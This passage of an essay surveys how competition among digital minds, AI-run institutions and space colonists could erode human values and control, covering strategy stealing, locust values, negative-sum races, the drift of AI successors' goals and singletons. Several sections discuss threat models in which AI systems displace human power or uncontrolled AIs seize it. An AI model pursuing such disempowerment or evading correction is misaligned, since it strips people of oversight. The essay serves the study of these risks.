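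Too little is known about what consciousness does to say how likely the first scenario is. Even if consciousness survived, that would not be enough for a good outcome, because pain is useful too and a conscious mind could have a terrible life.

### Work without play

In Bostrom's second scenario, minds remain conscious, but love, humour, games and art no longer help them compete. The most successful minds do endless repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

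People do many things that don't maximise their number of descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Bostrom's explanation is that our desires evolved in a different environment and selection has not yet adapted them to the present one. Selection might eventually favour groups like the Hutterites, a Christian group that rejects birth control and had about nine children per woman in the mid-twentieth century. It could act much faster among digital minds, which can copy themselves almost instantly.

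This can't be the whole explanation, because people also danced and told jokes in the Stone Age. Some biologists think that such behaviour advertises qualities that are hard to see directly, just as only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail. Bostrom doubts that this would keep digital minds writing poetry to impress one another. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind directly, as lenders now check a borrower's bank statements instead of looking for an expensive watch. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

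The point about auditors depends on their being able to read a mind's abilities from its code. If they have to judge minds by their behaviour, as AI developers do today, minds will still need to show what they can do, but doing so in a coding test would be less worthwhile than doing so at a party.

Pleasure has a better chance of surviving than play. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that natural selection often supports welfare as a side effect. Eating is pleasant, for example, because the pleasure makes animals eat enough. If enjoyment motivates digital minds in the same way, the minds that win the competition might love their repetitive work. Their lives would then be happy but very narrow, which is close to the loss Alexander feared in the em economy.

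### Surviving with a shrinking share

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing, for minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies. Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, which devote everything to growth. Eudaemonic agents could lose by dying out, or by controlling less and less of the world even if they survive and become richer.

Suppose the two groups start with equal wealth and both earn a 5% annual return. The fitness-maximizers reinvest all of it. The eudaemonic agents reinvest four-fifths and spend the rest on things they enjoy, so their wealth grows by 4% a year. After a century they are about 50 times richer, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 50% to 28%. After three centuries it is about 5%. Growth can't continue at these rates forever, and when it stops, the fitness-maximizers will own nearly everything.

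Bostrom considers this a disaster even if nobody is robbed, because the eudaemonic agents could have used those resources for something worthwhile. He also doubts that these agents would be safe, since more productive rivals might seize their property or persuade governments to pass laws against their interests. Some might change their values, or have descendants who did. A million people might all want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

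Eudaemonic minds might survive a war because, as Bostrom notes, alliances could include both kinds of mind. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the eudaemonic members of the winning side might be secure forever. But war would be a wasteful and risky way to reach a settlement that everyone could have made at the start.

### Races that leave everyone worse off

Property rights offer no protection where nobody owns anything yet, as in space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who send "seeds" to nearby stars, where each seed grows into a colony that launches more seeds towards stars further away. If no one can enforce a claim to stars that nobody has reached, only the colonists with the highest sustainable average speed will stay at the frontier. The colonists may have started with different aims, but selection determines how those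 at the frontier behave. Any who stop to enjoy a star can survive there, but others will reach the stars beyond it first.

Travelling faster can waste a lot of energy. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light covers ten light-years in about 10.1 years. At 99.9% it arrives 33 days earlier, but it has three and a half times as much kinetic energy. A lone traveller would have little reason to use the extra energy, but it may be worth using if the first to arrive takes the star.

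This is a negative-sum race, a competition that leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. Suppose two groups are heading for a star with 100 units of usable resources. A group uses 10 units to travel at moderate speed and 40 to travel fast. If the groups arrive together, they share the star's resources equally. If one arrives first, it takes 90 units and leaves 10 for the other. The table shows each group's share minus the units it used to travel. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Hanson.

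| | B travels at moderate speed | B travels fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A travels at moderate speed** | A 40, B 40 | A 0, B 50 |
| **A travels fast** | A 50, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

Whatever B does, A gets 10 more units by travelling fast, and the same is true of B. So both travel fast and get 10 units each, although each could have had 40. Neither made a mistake or wanted this result.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops, fish farms that pollute the lake they depend on, and much else. Competition pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value, even though they all end up no further ahead. He calls such competition Moloch, after the ancient god who, in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, stands for whatever makes civilisation so cruel. In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Their numbers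 grow until food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food then survive slightly more often, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

Alexander names four things that have kept human life from getting this bad. Sometimes there are more resources than people need. Cruelty has physical limits, because starving or exhausted workers produce less. Businesses and politicians often win by giving customers and voters what they want. And people can coordinate through laws, customs and agreements. He expects technology to weaken the first three, leaving only coordination. Minds that copy themselves can use up any surplus, machines don't need sleep, and a company that can replace its workers with robots no longer has to offer conditions that people will accept.

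### How agreement can end a race

The two groups in the table could agree that anyone who travels fast must give the other 15 units. If B keeps the agreement, A gets 40 units by travelling at moderate speed and 35 by travelling fast. If B breaks it, A gets 15 units by travelling at moderate speed and 10 by travelling fast. Moderate speed is now the better choice in both cases, and if both groups choose it, neither has to give up any units.

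Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races of this kind, because nobody involved wants them to continue. He hopes that a more advanced civilisation will be better at bargaining, making binding commitments and understanding where a race leads. But he thinks it is far from obvious that anyone will be able to make lasting commitments while technology is still changing.

Enforcement is especially hard in space. In the example, any fine above 10 units deters breaches if every breach is punished. If only half are punished, the fine must exceed 20, and if only one in ten is, it must exceed 100, which is more than the star contains. In an online discussion of his paper, Hanson called colonists who break the rules "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before it was legally open. He argued that because the frontier already moves at the highest sustainable speed, the resources needed to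 catch sooners grow roughly exponentially with their lead. An agreement would therefore work best if the colonists made it before they left and could check one another's ships.

People might also hold back out of kindness. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to treat people as 100% selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. If that means valuing a rival's gain at a twentieth of one's own, that much kindness would not be enough in the example. If B travelled at moderate speed, A would value moderate speed at 42 and fast travel at 50. A would have to value B's gains at more than a quarter of its own to prefer moderate speed. A little kindness can stop a race when cheating brings a small advantage, and it can make people readier to support an agreement. But among Hanson's colonists, those who held back out of kindness would fall behind.

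### Institutions that need people less

Competition could also take control away from humans without a race through space or any change to human minds. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need people to make and buy goods. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, which has limited the damage they could do.

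AI could reduce this dependence one sensible step at a time. Companies and governments would hand over work to AI to keep up with their rivals, as Hendrycks described. This could happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Because these states need less tax from their citizens, they have less reason to listen to them.

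Humans might at first become richer while losing influence, much like Bostrom's eudaemonic agents. Later, AI businesses might outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities. If AI systems were by then making the decisions that shaped the long-term future, succession would have happened without a takeover and without anyone choosing it.

One objection is that people would notice and stop the process while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Many countries did eventually restrict smoking, which offers some hope. But the public kept both its votes and its economic importance throughout the fight over tobacco, and it might be losing its economic importance during a fight over AI.

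One institution might also protect people from another. If AI took everyone's jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay citizens an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. This is a real danger, but governments respond to their citizens for other reasons too. Norway was a democracy before it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions that work well before a government gains a new source of income may survive the change, so it matters how much people do to strengthen them before their labour loses its value.

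*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. The assumption is questionable because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and international trade, and mass unemployment could disrupt all of these by causing unrest or a collapse in spending. The disruption might give people time to respond, but it would be painful, and competition could resume afterwards.

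Carlsmith's distinction between human workers becoming uncompetitive and human values becoming uncompetitive may be more helpful. The first could happen without the second, because highly capable AIs might work on people's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues answer that every AI could do what it was told while society drifted away from what people want. But if the AIs were loyal, this drift would be another race that none of the people they served wanted, and the AIs could help to negotiate and enforce an agreement to end it. That would not work with competitors who wanted growth for its own sake, since they would not see the race as a waste.

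## Whether good values can match ruthless ones

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lost ground because they spent part of their returns on things they enjoyed. They could instead have reinvested everything until growth ended, as their rivals did, and then had half of the total to enjoy.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) put this idea in a general form in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something equivalent and gain about as much. If people with good values start with 60% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 60%. Strategy stealing means copying a ruthless rival's methods but using what is gained for different ends.

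The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible. The proof works because both players can make the same moves, and it is not obvious that agents with different values can do the same.

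The usual example compares a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, with a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Neither values factories or rockets for their own sake, but both need them. They could behave identically for millions of years and differ only at the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. In that case, competition would not favour the worse goal.

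In the discussion of the essay, Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that defers to its users' judgement will repeat their mistakes, which a rival AI could exploit. Christiano replied that users need not choose the strategy. They could ask their AI to gain resources and leave them in control of the result, and a still smarter AI could help train it to recognise which resources matter. This answers the objection only if people can build AIs that reliably do what they ask. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

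### Human workers and human values

Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in a July 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete. He thinks humans can't compete as workers, because advanced AI will eventually do almost every job more efficiently. Some people expect a lasting demand for human priests and poets, but Carlsmith points out that this assumes humans will still have the money to pay them.

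However, workers need not share the aims their work serves. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values favour. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children benefit. The parents don't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, AIs could earn money and fight wars for people who could do neither, then give them the resources to spend as they liked.

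Carlsmith finds this a strange picture and doubts that values can be separated so neatly from abilities. But he uses it to distinguish two disadvantages of having good values. One is the difficulty of making an AI pursue them. A company can easily count clicks, for example, but it can't easily measure whether its website improves people's lives, so it may be cheaper to train an AI to maximise clicks. AI researchers call this kind of disadvantage an alignment tax, and better technology might remove it. The other comes from the content of the values, and would remain even if every AI did exactly what people wanted.

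### Locust values

Carlsmith's main example of the second disadvantage is a rival with locust values, whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser that reaches a new galaxy wants to turn it into paperclips, so it has a reason not to waste the galaxy. A locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

No bargain can stop a negative-sum race with locusts. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would both gain by agreeing to slow down, because both lose from such a race, but a locust would not gain because it values burning resources for its own sake. Refusing to join an arms race, as people sometimes do in the hope that the other side will do the same, doesn't help either, because locusts would carry on building weapons regardless.

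Carlsmith admits that the example is a little unfair, because he can search every possible set of values for one that beats good values. But even if nobody creates a locust on purpose, selection could gradually move the surviving organisations towards locust values if those that value growth for its own sake tend to beat those that treat it as a means to something else.

### What a 1% speed advantage is worth

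Suppose two civilisations set out together along a line of 1,000 galaxies, each a million light years from the next. Their ships must stop at every galaxy to refuel. The careful civilisation leaves the galaxies intact and travels at 80% of the speed of light. The other, the locusts, burns every galaxy it reaches, which makes it 1% faster. Each step takes the careful civilisation 1.25 million years and the locusts about 12,400 years less. If the first to reach a galaxy can keep it, the locusts take all 1,000. These figures are illustrative.

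If the careful civilisation burned its galaxies too, it would keep up with the locusts and might win half of the line, but it would have burned nearly everything it won. Strategy stealing would preserve its influence but destroy what it wanted the influence for. With a head start of 1.24 million years, it could stop burning for the last 100 galaxies and still reach them first.

Now suppose that ships can fly directly from home to all 1,000 galaxies, and that burning the home galaxy makes every ship 1% faster. The careful civilisation can match the locusts' speed by burning its home galaxy. It can then expect to win about 500 others, which it has no reason to burn because its ships don't need to go any further. So the same 1% decides the race if colonists must move step by step, but hardly matters if they can launch everything at the start.

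Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation could launch large numbers of self-replicating probes directly over great distances, using few resources by astronomical standards. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asks how much more it would take to go as fast as possible. He concludes that fuel would use only a very small share of the resources within reach.

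Part of the reason is that extra energy adds less and less speed as a ship approaches the speed of light. Increasing a ship's speed from 80% to 80.8% of the speed of light takes about 5% more energy, which a careful civilisation could easily supply. The energy needed for another 1% increase rises steeply closer to the speed of light, and above about 99.01% such an increase is impossible. Radiation and collisions with dust may limit ships to a lower speed. Once both sides reach that limit, burning more fuel gives neither an advantage.

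Sandberg allows for exceptions. Rivals at the speed limit might launch enormous numbers of probes as "lottery tickets", each with a small chance of arriving first, which could use up any amount of resources. *Relativistic Colonization*, an essay about the incentives of individual colonisers, predicts that they will burn most resources as rocket fuel. But colonisers who want the resources for something else have a reason to agree on limits before they leave, and only those who want nothing except to expand would refuse.

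The distance between the starting points also matters. If locusts are 1% faster, a civilisation fleeing directly away from them can stay ahead for 100 times the original gap. If the gap is 10 light years, that is only 1,000 light years, a small part of one galaxy. A gap of a billion light years would give it 100 billion, far more than the roughly 15 billion that Sandberg estimates a ship at nearly the speed of light could ever cover, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. Two civilisations that started a billion light years apart would therefore split the reachable universe almost evenly.

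Carl Shulman has argued that the real handicap would be far smaller than 1%. A good civilisation's probes could race just as hard as the locusts' and start creating happy lives only when there was nothing left to race for. The extra instructions for this might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would leave them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Waiting that long would take great self-control, which Shulman thought would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

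Shulman's argument is convincing for direct launches but weaker for a long series of steps, because probes that raced as hard as the locusts would burn most of the galaxies along the way. He replies that the probes could stop well before the end, since burning a galaxy makes sense only while it helps to win more than one other galaxy. The good civilisation could still lose much of what it might have had.

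### Attack and defence in space

All of this assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, describes one reason to think so. A laser beam from Andromeda takes 2.5 million years to reach our galaxy, and the people aiming it would see our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years earlier. They could predict a star's position well enough to hit it, but a fleet or habitat that had changed course even slightly could be almost anywhere.

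Invaders must also carry the fuel to slow down when they arrive, because they can't count on finding equipment there to help them brake (Marginal Revolution, *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, 2026). By Sandberg's formula, even a perfect rocket travelling at 87% of the speed of light must begin braking with a mass of 3.7 tons for every ton it delivers, and a fusion rocket would need about 64,000 tons. The first settlers have to brake too, but they may have had thousands of years to build defences by the time an invader arrives.

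Defenders could also threaten to destroy their own resources. Sandberg expects this to deter anyone who wants those resources, because the invader would use up a great deal and gain nothing. He makes an exception for invaders with other goals. These might include locusts, which want resources consumed as fast as possible and may not mind who consumes them.

Attackers who want only to destroy have an easier task, because a projectile doesn't need to slow down. The most efficient structures in space may also be too large to dodge one. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence will win. One commenter on his talk put the probability at about 80% and inferred that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value.

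That estimate seems too optimistic. If defence is easy, good civilisations and locusts can both keep the galaxies they have. Arriving first then matters even more, because nobody can take those galaxies back later. Easy defence therefore protects good values only if the civilisations that hold them can expand as fast as locusts.

### Scruples, fragile people and haste

Good values could also be a handicap against rivals much less extreme than locusts. Someone who refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than someone who will do anything. The most effective methods might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. A paperclip maximiser can use them without undermining its own goal, but a utilitarian who did the same would cause the harm they wanted to prevent. Carlsmith doesn't find the success of liberal democracies very reassuring on this point, because it covers only about a century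 and a small range of possible political systems.

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that harsh competition during human evolution produced kindness and friendship, because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. Rules such as "do not steal" save people from having to calculate, every time, whether a theft would bring retaliation. A reputation for keeping such rules can be worth more than the opportunities a person gives up to keep them.

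Millidge adds that this happens only when agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. Advanced AIs might not satisfy these conditions. An AI doesn't need allies if it is stronger than all the others combined, or rules if it can work out exactly when cheating would benefit it. The conditions seem especially unlikely to hold at the frontier in space, where colonists may never meet the same rival twice. They also do little for humans if, as Hendrycks expects, humans have nothing to offer in return. Competition might therefore favour honesty among AIs without favouring kindness to people.

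Humans are also fragile. Keeping them alive need not slow a civilisation much, since one that spent a thousandth of its resources on them would give up only a thousandth of its growth. Blackmail is a greater danger, because a rival that couldn't win a war might still be able to kill billions of people, and could demand a great deal for not doing so. People who live on planets would be particularly exposed, because an attacker can predict a planet's path much better than that of a habitat that keeps changing course. A civilisation that cared only about paper clips would be harder to blackmail this way, though it would still want to protect its factories.

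Haste could be another advantage. An agent that never asks whether its methods cause suffering can launch its ships while others are still debating. Sandberg gives a formula for how much delay a civilisation can afford. If one ship travels at speed v₁ and another leaves *d* years later at a higher speed v₂, the later ship arrives first when

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

where *L* is the distance in light years and the speeds are fractions of the speed of light. Over a billion light years, at speeds close to that of light, being faster by one part in a billion makes up for a delay of about one year. One part in a million makes up for a thousand years. A civilisation could therefore spend a thousand years thinking about what it wanted, provided that its ships improved even slightly in the meantime.

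A group that leaves later can sometimes arrive sooner. In one of Sandberg's examples, a rich group reaches a star 200 light years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it left immediately, but it could arrive in 214 by first collecting resources nearby and then setting out at a higher speed. The rich group could do the same, however, and once ships can reach their maximum speed, waiting no longer makes them faster, so each year of reflection would give a hasty rival a year's lead at every galaxy.

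### Whether values and competition will decouple

Strategy stealing requires an agent to behave like its rivals for as long as competition lasts and then return to its original goals. If agents can do that, competition will stop affecting which values survive, and the two will "decouple". The values of whoever is in power at that point could then last indefinitely. Many AI safety researchers expect decoupling, but one critic of the idea puts the probability that competition will keep shaping values at more than 30%.

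The critic argues that an agent that postpones its goals for a million years will have to redesign itself many times or hand over to new agents, and each new version or agent must still care about the original goals. Ensuring this takes effort. An agent content with any powerful successor can skip that effort and grow faster. Carlsmith has this advantage in mind when he lists indifference to changing values among the ways strategy stealing could fail.

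Suppose two lineages start out equal in size, but one loses 1% of its size in every generation because it checks its successors carefully. Its share of the total falls from 50% to 27% after 100 generations and to below 1% after 500. If it loses the 1% only once because the problem is then solved permanently, its share stays at 49.7%. The debate therefore depends largely on whether the loss recurs with each new generation.

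People who expect decoupling think it won't. Computers can compare spare copies of a file and correct any errors, so they can preserve information much more accurately than genes can. An AI clever enough to design its own successor might work out how to give any mind the goals it chose, then reuse that method for every successor. Even if checking still took a lot of resources, an agent could lose far more to a disloyal successor, so a sensible agent would check anyway.

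However, copying a mind accurately is much easier than designing a better one. If an AI stored its goals in a separate file, it could pass the file on unchanged, but today's neural networks have no such file. The task may also become harder as AIs improve. A superintelligent AI could probably check a mind of human ability in minutes, but its successor would be at least as intelligent as it is and might work in a new way. An AI could avoid the problem by making only exact copies of itself, but then it would stop improving while its rivals kept improving.

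History gives the critic some support. Some colonies that broke away from their parent countries became very influential and spread much of the parent country's culture. The most powerful societies today are not those that try hardest to stop their members from changing their minds. But humans can't copy their minds or inspect one another's thoughts, so this is weak evidence about AIs that can.

If the critic is right, competition will work against any goal that an agent holds rigidly, whether good or bad. A paperclip maximiser would have to check its successors as carefully as a utilitarian would. Locusts would have less to check, since almost any fast-growing successor would suit them. Good values would also be easier to pass on if they were broad, because many different kinds of successor would satisfy someone who held them.

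The number of generations matters here, as it does in the race for galaxies. If probes fly directly to their destinations, only a few generations separate the first launch from the last arrival, so values have few chances to change along the way. Most of the redesigning would happen before anyone left, while the competitors were still close enough to watch one another.

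## What it would take to choose a successor

Good values would not need to be as competitive as ruthless ones if people could stop the competition between them. Competition also makes it hard to choose humanity's successors, because a country that handed control to one kind of AI could lose everything to a rival that had built another. Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which could let people decide the outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a group can ignore its rivals. None of them guarantees that anyone will choose well, or choose at all. A world government could ban a practice that ruins lives even if it wins wars, but its leaders might not see the danger or might not care.

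### A world government

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its successful claim to a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly everywhere that humans or their successors live, including in space.

Countries might create a world government voluntarily by giving more and more power to international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it finds trying to build weapons, but it cannot use force against a state that defies it. If global bodies could use such force, they would be a world government. A new religion or ideology could also unite people faster than anyone expects. Someone in the year 600 wondering whether a single state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought about the Byzantine and Persian empires, and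 would have missed the rise of Islam.

The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. China and the United States each start from roughly 15%, so a similar jump could leave one of them with nearly all of world output. AI might produce such a jump if one country's systems began to improve themselves well before anyone else's did.

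However, several countries might accelerate at about the same time, and a rich country cannot always conquer a poor one. North Korea has a tiny economy, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the growth of human societies from small bands to superpowers might suggest that one eventually will. A world government would also have to last, because competition could resume as soon as it broke up. Even a government that lasted a million years would cover only about a thousandth of the time Earth is likely to remain habitable.

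### Agreement among rivals

People sometimes solve such problems without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences, divided the area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. Countries have cooperated in a similar way to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

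Agreements are harder when the parties can't trust one another. Suppose two countries are quarrelling over 100 islands, and both believe the first has a 60% chance of winning a war and taking them all. If they split the islands 60 to 40, each gets what it could expect from fighting, and neither suffers the damage of a war. But the 60 islands might make the first country strong enough to demand the rest, so the second may prefer to fight now. The two countries may also disagree about the odds, because proving one's strength can reduce it. For instance, if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, it might make them easier to attack.

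Technology could help with both problems. Cryptographic methods might let a country prove one fact without revealing anything else. Countries could deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they broke a treaty. They could even build robots together to enforce it, if neither side could sabotage the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it might be to rule out sabotage. Contestants had to write harmless-looking software that checked whether an object was a real nuclear weapon but contained a hidden way to cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes.

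Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because an AI built from neural networks may understand its own workings no better than we understand our brains. He has some hope that people's aims will converge. Many political quarrels may really be about facts, which research could settle, and richer people have less to gain from fighting because each extra dollar matters less to them. But the diminishing value of money depends on human psychology, and competition could favour minds that never feel they have enough.

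Dealings between the United States and China in autumn 2026 suggest how far coordination currently reaches. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a shared view that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Bessent also insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a wider disagreement over rules. The two governments'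 announcements concern how armies use AI and do not limit which systems either country builds, or how quickly.

Companies face a different obstacle, antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued them, arguing that rivals harm their customers by agreeing to progress more slowly (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

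The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone. But in a July statement, senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani 2026: *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If the plaintiffs win, companies will be free to slow down only on their own, at a competitive disadvantage, unless the government acts. The plaintiffs would accept regulation or an official exemption, and they have a point that a private deal between powerful companies is a poor way to decide what is safe. However, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

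### Defences that let a group ignore its rivals

A group with strong enough defences would not need anyone else's agreement to keep a way of life that was bad for growth. The Andamanese kept such a way of life while no farmers could reach them by ship. Until a group had such defences, it could rely on strategy stealing. The expansion of the universe may help, since in tens of billions of years it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

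Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence. A group would also need great patience to put off pursuing its goals until it was secure. Strong defences would also produce many choices instead of one. One region might keep humans in charge while its neighbour handed control to AIs. If the neighbour's AIs mistreated the minds they ruled, nobody outside could stop them.

### How likely competition is to decide

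Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world somewhere almost no one would have chosen. If competition decides whenever all three conditions are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

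Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that no world government will form, a 50% chance that strong coordination will also fail if none does, and a 50% chance that defence will have no strong advantage if both are missing. The chance that competition continues is then at least 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. It could be higher because a world government might form and still let competition continue. The table shows the result for other illustrative figures.

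| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 21% | 21% | 21% | 0.9% |

To get below 1%, someone who kept the first two figures would have to be more than 95% sure that defence will have a strong advantage. Someone equally confident about all three conditions would have to be about 79% sure of each.

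The second and third probabilities have to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have failed. If the world never forms a government, the likely reasons include mutual distrust and undetectable cheating, which would also make other agreements harder. A person might give each condition an 80% chance when considered separately, multiply the three 20% chances of failure, and get a 0.8% chance that all three fail. If the lack of a world government would lower their confidence in each of the other two conditions to 50%, the right answer is 5%.

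Assadi reduces the total to allow for the chance that humans die out or that uncontrolled AIs seize power first. If that chance is 20%, the total falls from 10% to 8%. In an AI takeover, AIs would succeed humans without an evolutionary future.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that competition determines the outcome when all three conditions are absent. Strategy stealing is a reason to doubt this, since agents that can compete as hard as anyone while keeping their aims might preserve their values through an endless contest. If competition determined the outcome in only 70% of the worlds that lack all three conditions, the 10% would fall to 7%. That is still far too high to ignore, so Assadi's modest conclusion that nobody should rule out an evolutionary future holds even with a fair amount of doubt about his assumption.

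### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

Bostrom went further in his 2004 essay, arguing that if evolution by default leads to minds that lose consciousness or do nothing but work, only a singleton can prevent it.

Bostrom considered two remedies. The first was to stop such minds from arising. Careful checking could prevent random copying errors, but new kinds of mind could also appear when ems combined modules, learned new things or improved themselves. Preventing all of that might require a society in which nothing ever changed. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

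The other remedy was to change which minds succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies. Suppose fitness-maximizers and eudaemonic agents share a country and start with equal wealth, which again grows by 5% and 4% a year respectively. A tax that takes half a percentage point of growth from the first group and gives it to the second makes both grow by 4.5%, so their shares stay equal. The country doesn't have to ban anything, and it keeps the benefit of its most productive businesses.

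The tax stops selection among agents inside the country, but not between countries. If an equally rich neighbour contains only fitness-maximizers and so grows by 5% a year, the taxing country's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 38% after a century and about 8% after five centuries. A singleton would avoid this problem because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom added that governments might see the decline coming and drop the tax long before they fell behind.

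The term "singleton" covers much more than dictatorship. Bostrom (2005) explains in *What is a Singleton?* that a democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. Even a moral code could qualify, if its followers favoured one another so reliably that everyone else had reason to join. A singleton could contain enormous variety and allow experiments, because it could step in if one went badly wrong.

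A stable alliance of leading powers would count as well, so Bostrom's claim overlaps a good deal with Assadi's second condition. The two positions differ more over defence. Strong defences would protect Bostrom's local powers from conquest, but faster rivals would still take everything unclaimed.

Mild laws do not remove the worry about tyranny, because a singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Its citizens could vote and travel freely for centuries and still have no recourse if the people or machines holding that power began to ignore them.

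### Making a choice last

Even after people had stopped the competition and chosen a successor, later generations could drift away from that choice. Leaders die, and the people who replace them often disagree with them. Assadi thinks AIs with stable goals could prevent this if they made the most important decisions and enforced the laws. AIs don't have to age, and if an AI's goals drifted, people could restore an earlier version of it.

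A reset works only if someone notices the drift and still wants to undo it. Bostrom suggests a safety pact, in which a mind that plans to alter itself first gives trusted agents the power to reverse the change. An em could give this power to an unmodified copy of itself.

Space colonisation makes the problem harder, because a government on Earth can't supervise colonies millions of light years away. Bostrom proposes that every colonist have a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that its descendants must share this desire. Checks on new minds would become stricter as technology improved. If each generation had a 0.1% chance of failing to pass on the desire, a line of colonists would have only about a 37% chance of preserving it for 1,000 generations. But if the risk started at 0.1% and halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below 0.2% however long the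 line continued. The singleton could delay colonisation until it had the technology to do this.

It is uncertain whether anyone could improve the checks that quickly. Bostrom treats this as a technical problem for a very advanced civilisation, which seems fair for simple rules such as a ban on attacking other colonies. It would be much harder to pass on a rich set of human values that people can't write down.

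### What control could cost

The stability that preserves a good choice would also preserve a bad one. Physicist Jess Riedel, whose definition appears in *What is lock-in?*, considers values locked in when a singleton run by advanced AI holds them and they do not change over time. If the world's rulers in 1700 had been able to lock in their values, they might well have made slavery permanent. People today may be making equally serious errors that are just as hard for them to see.

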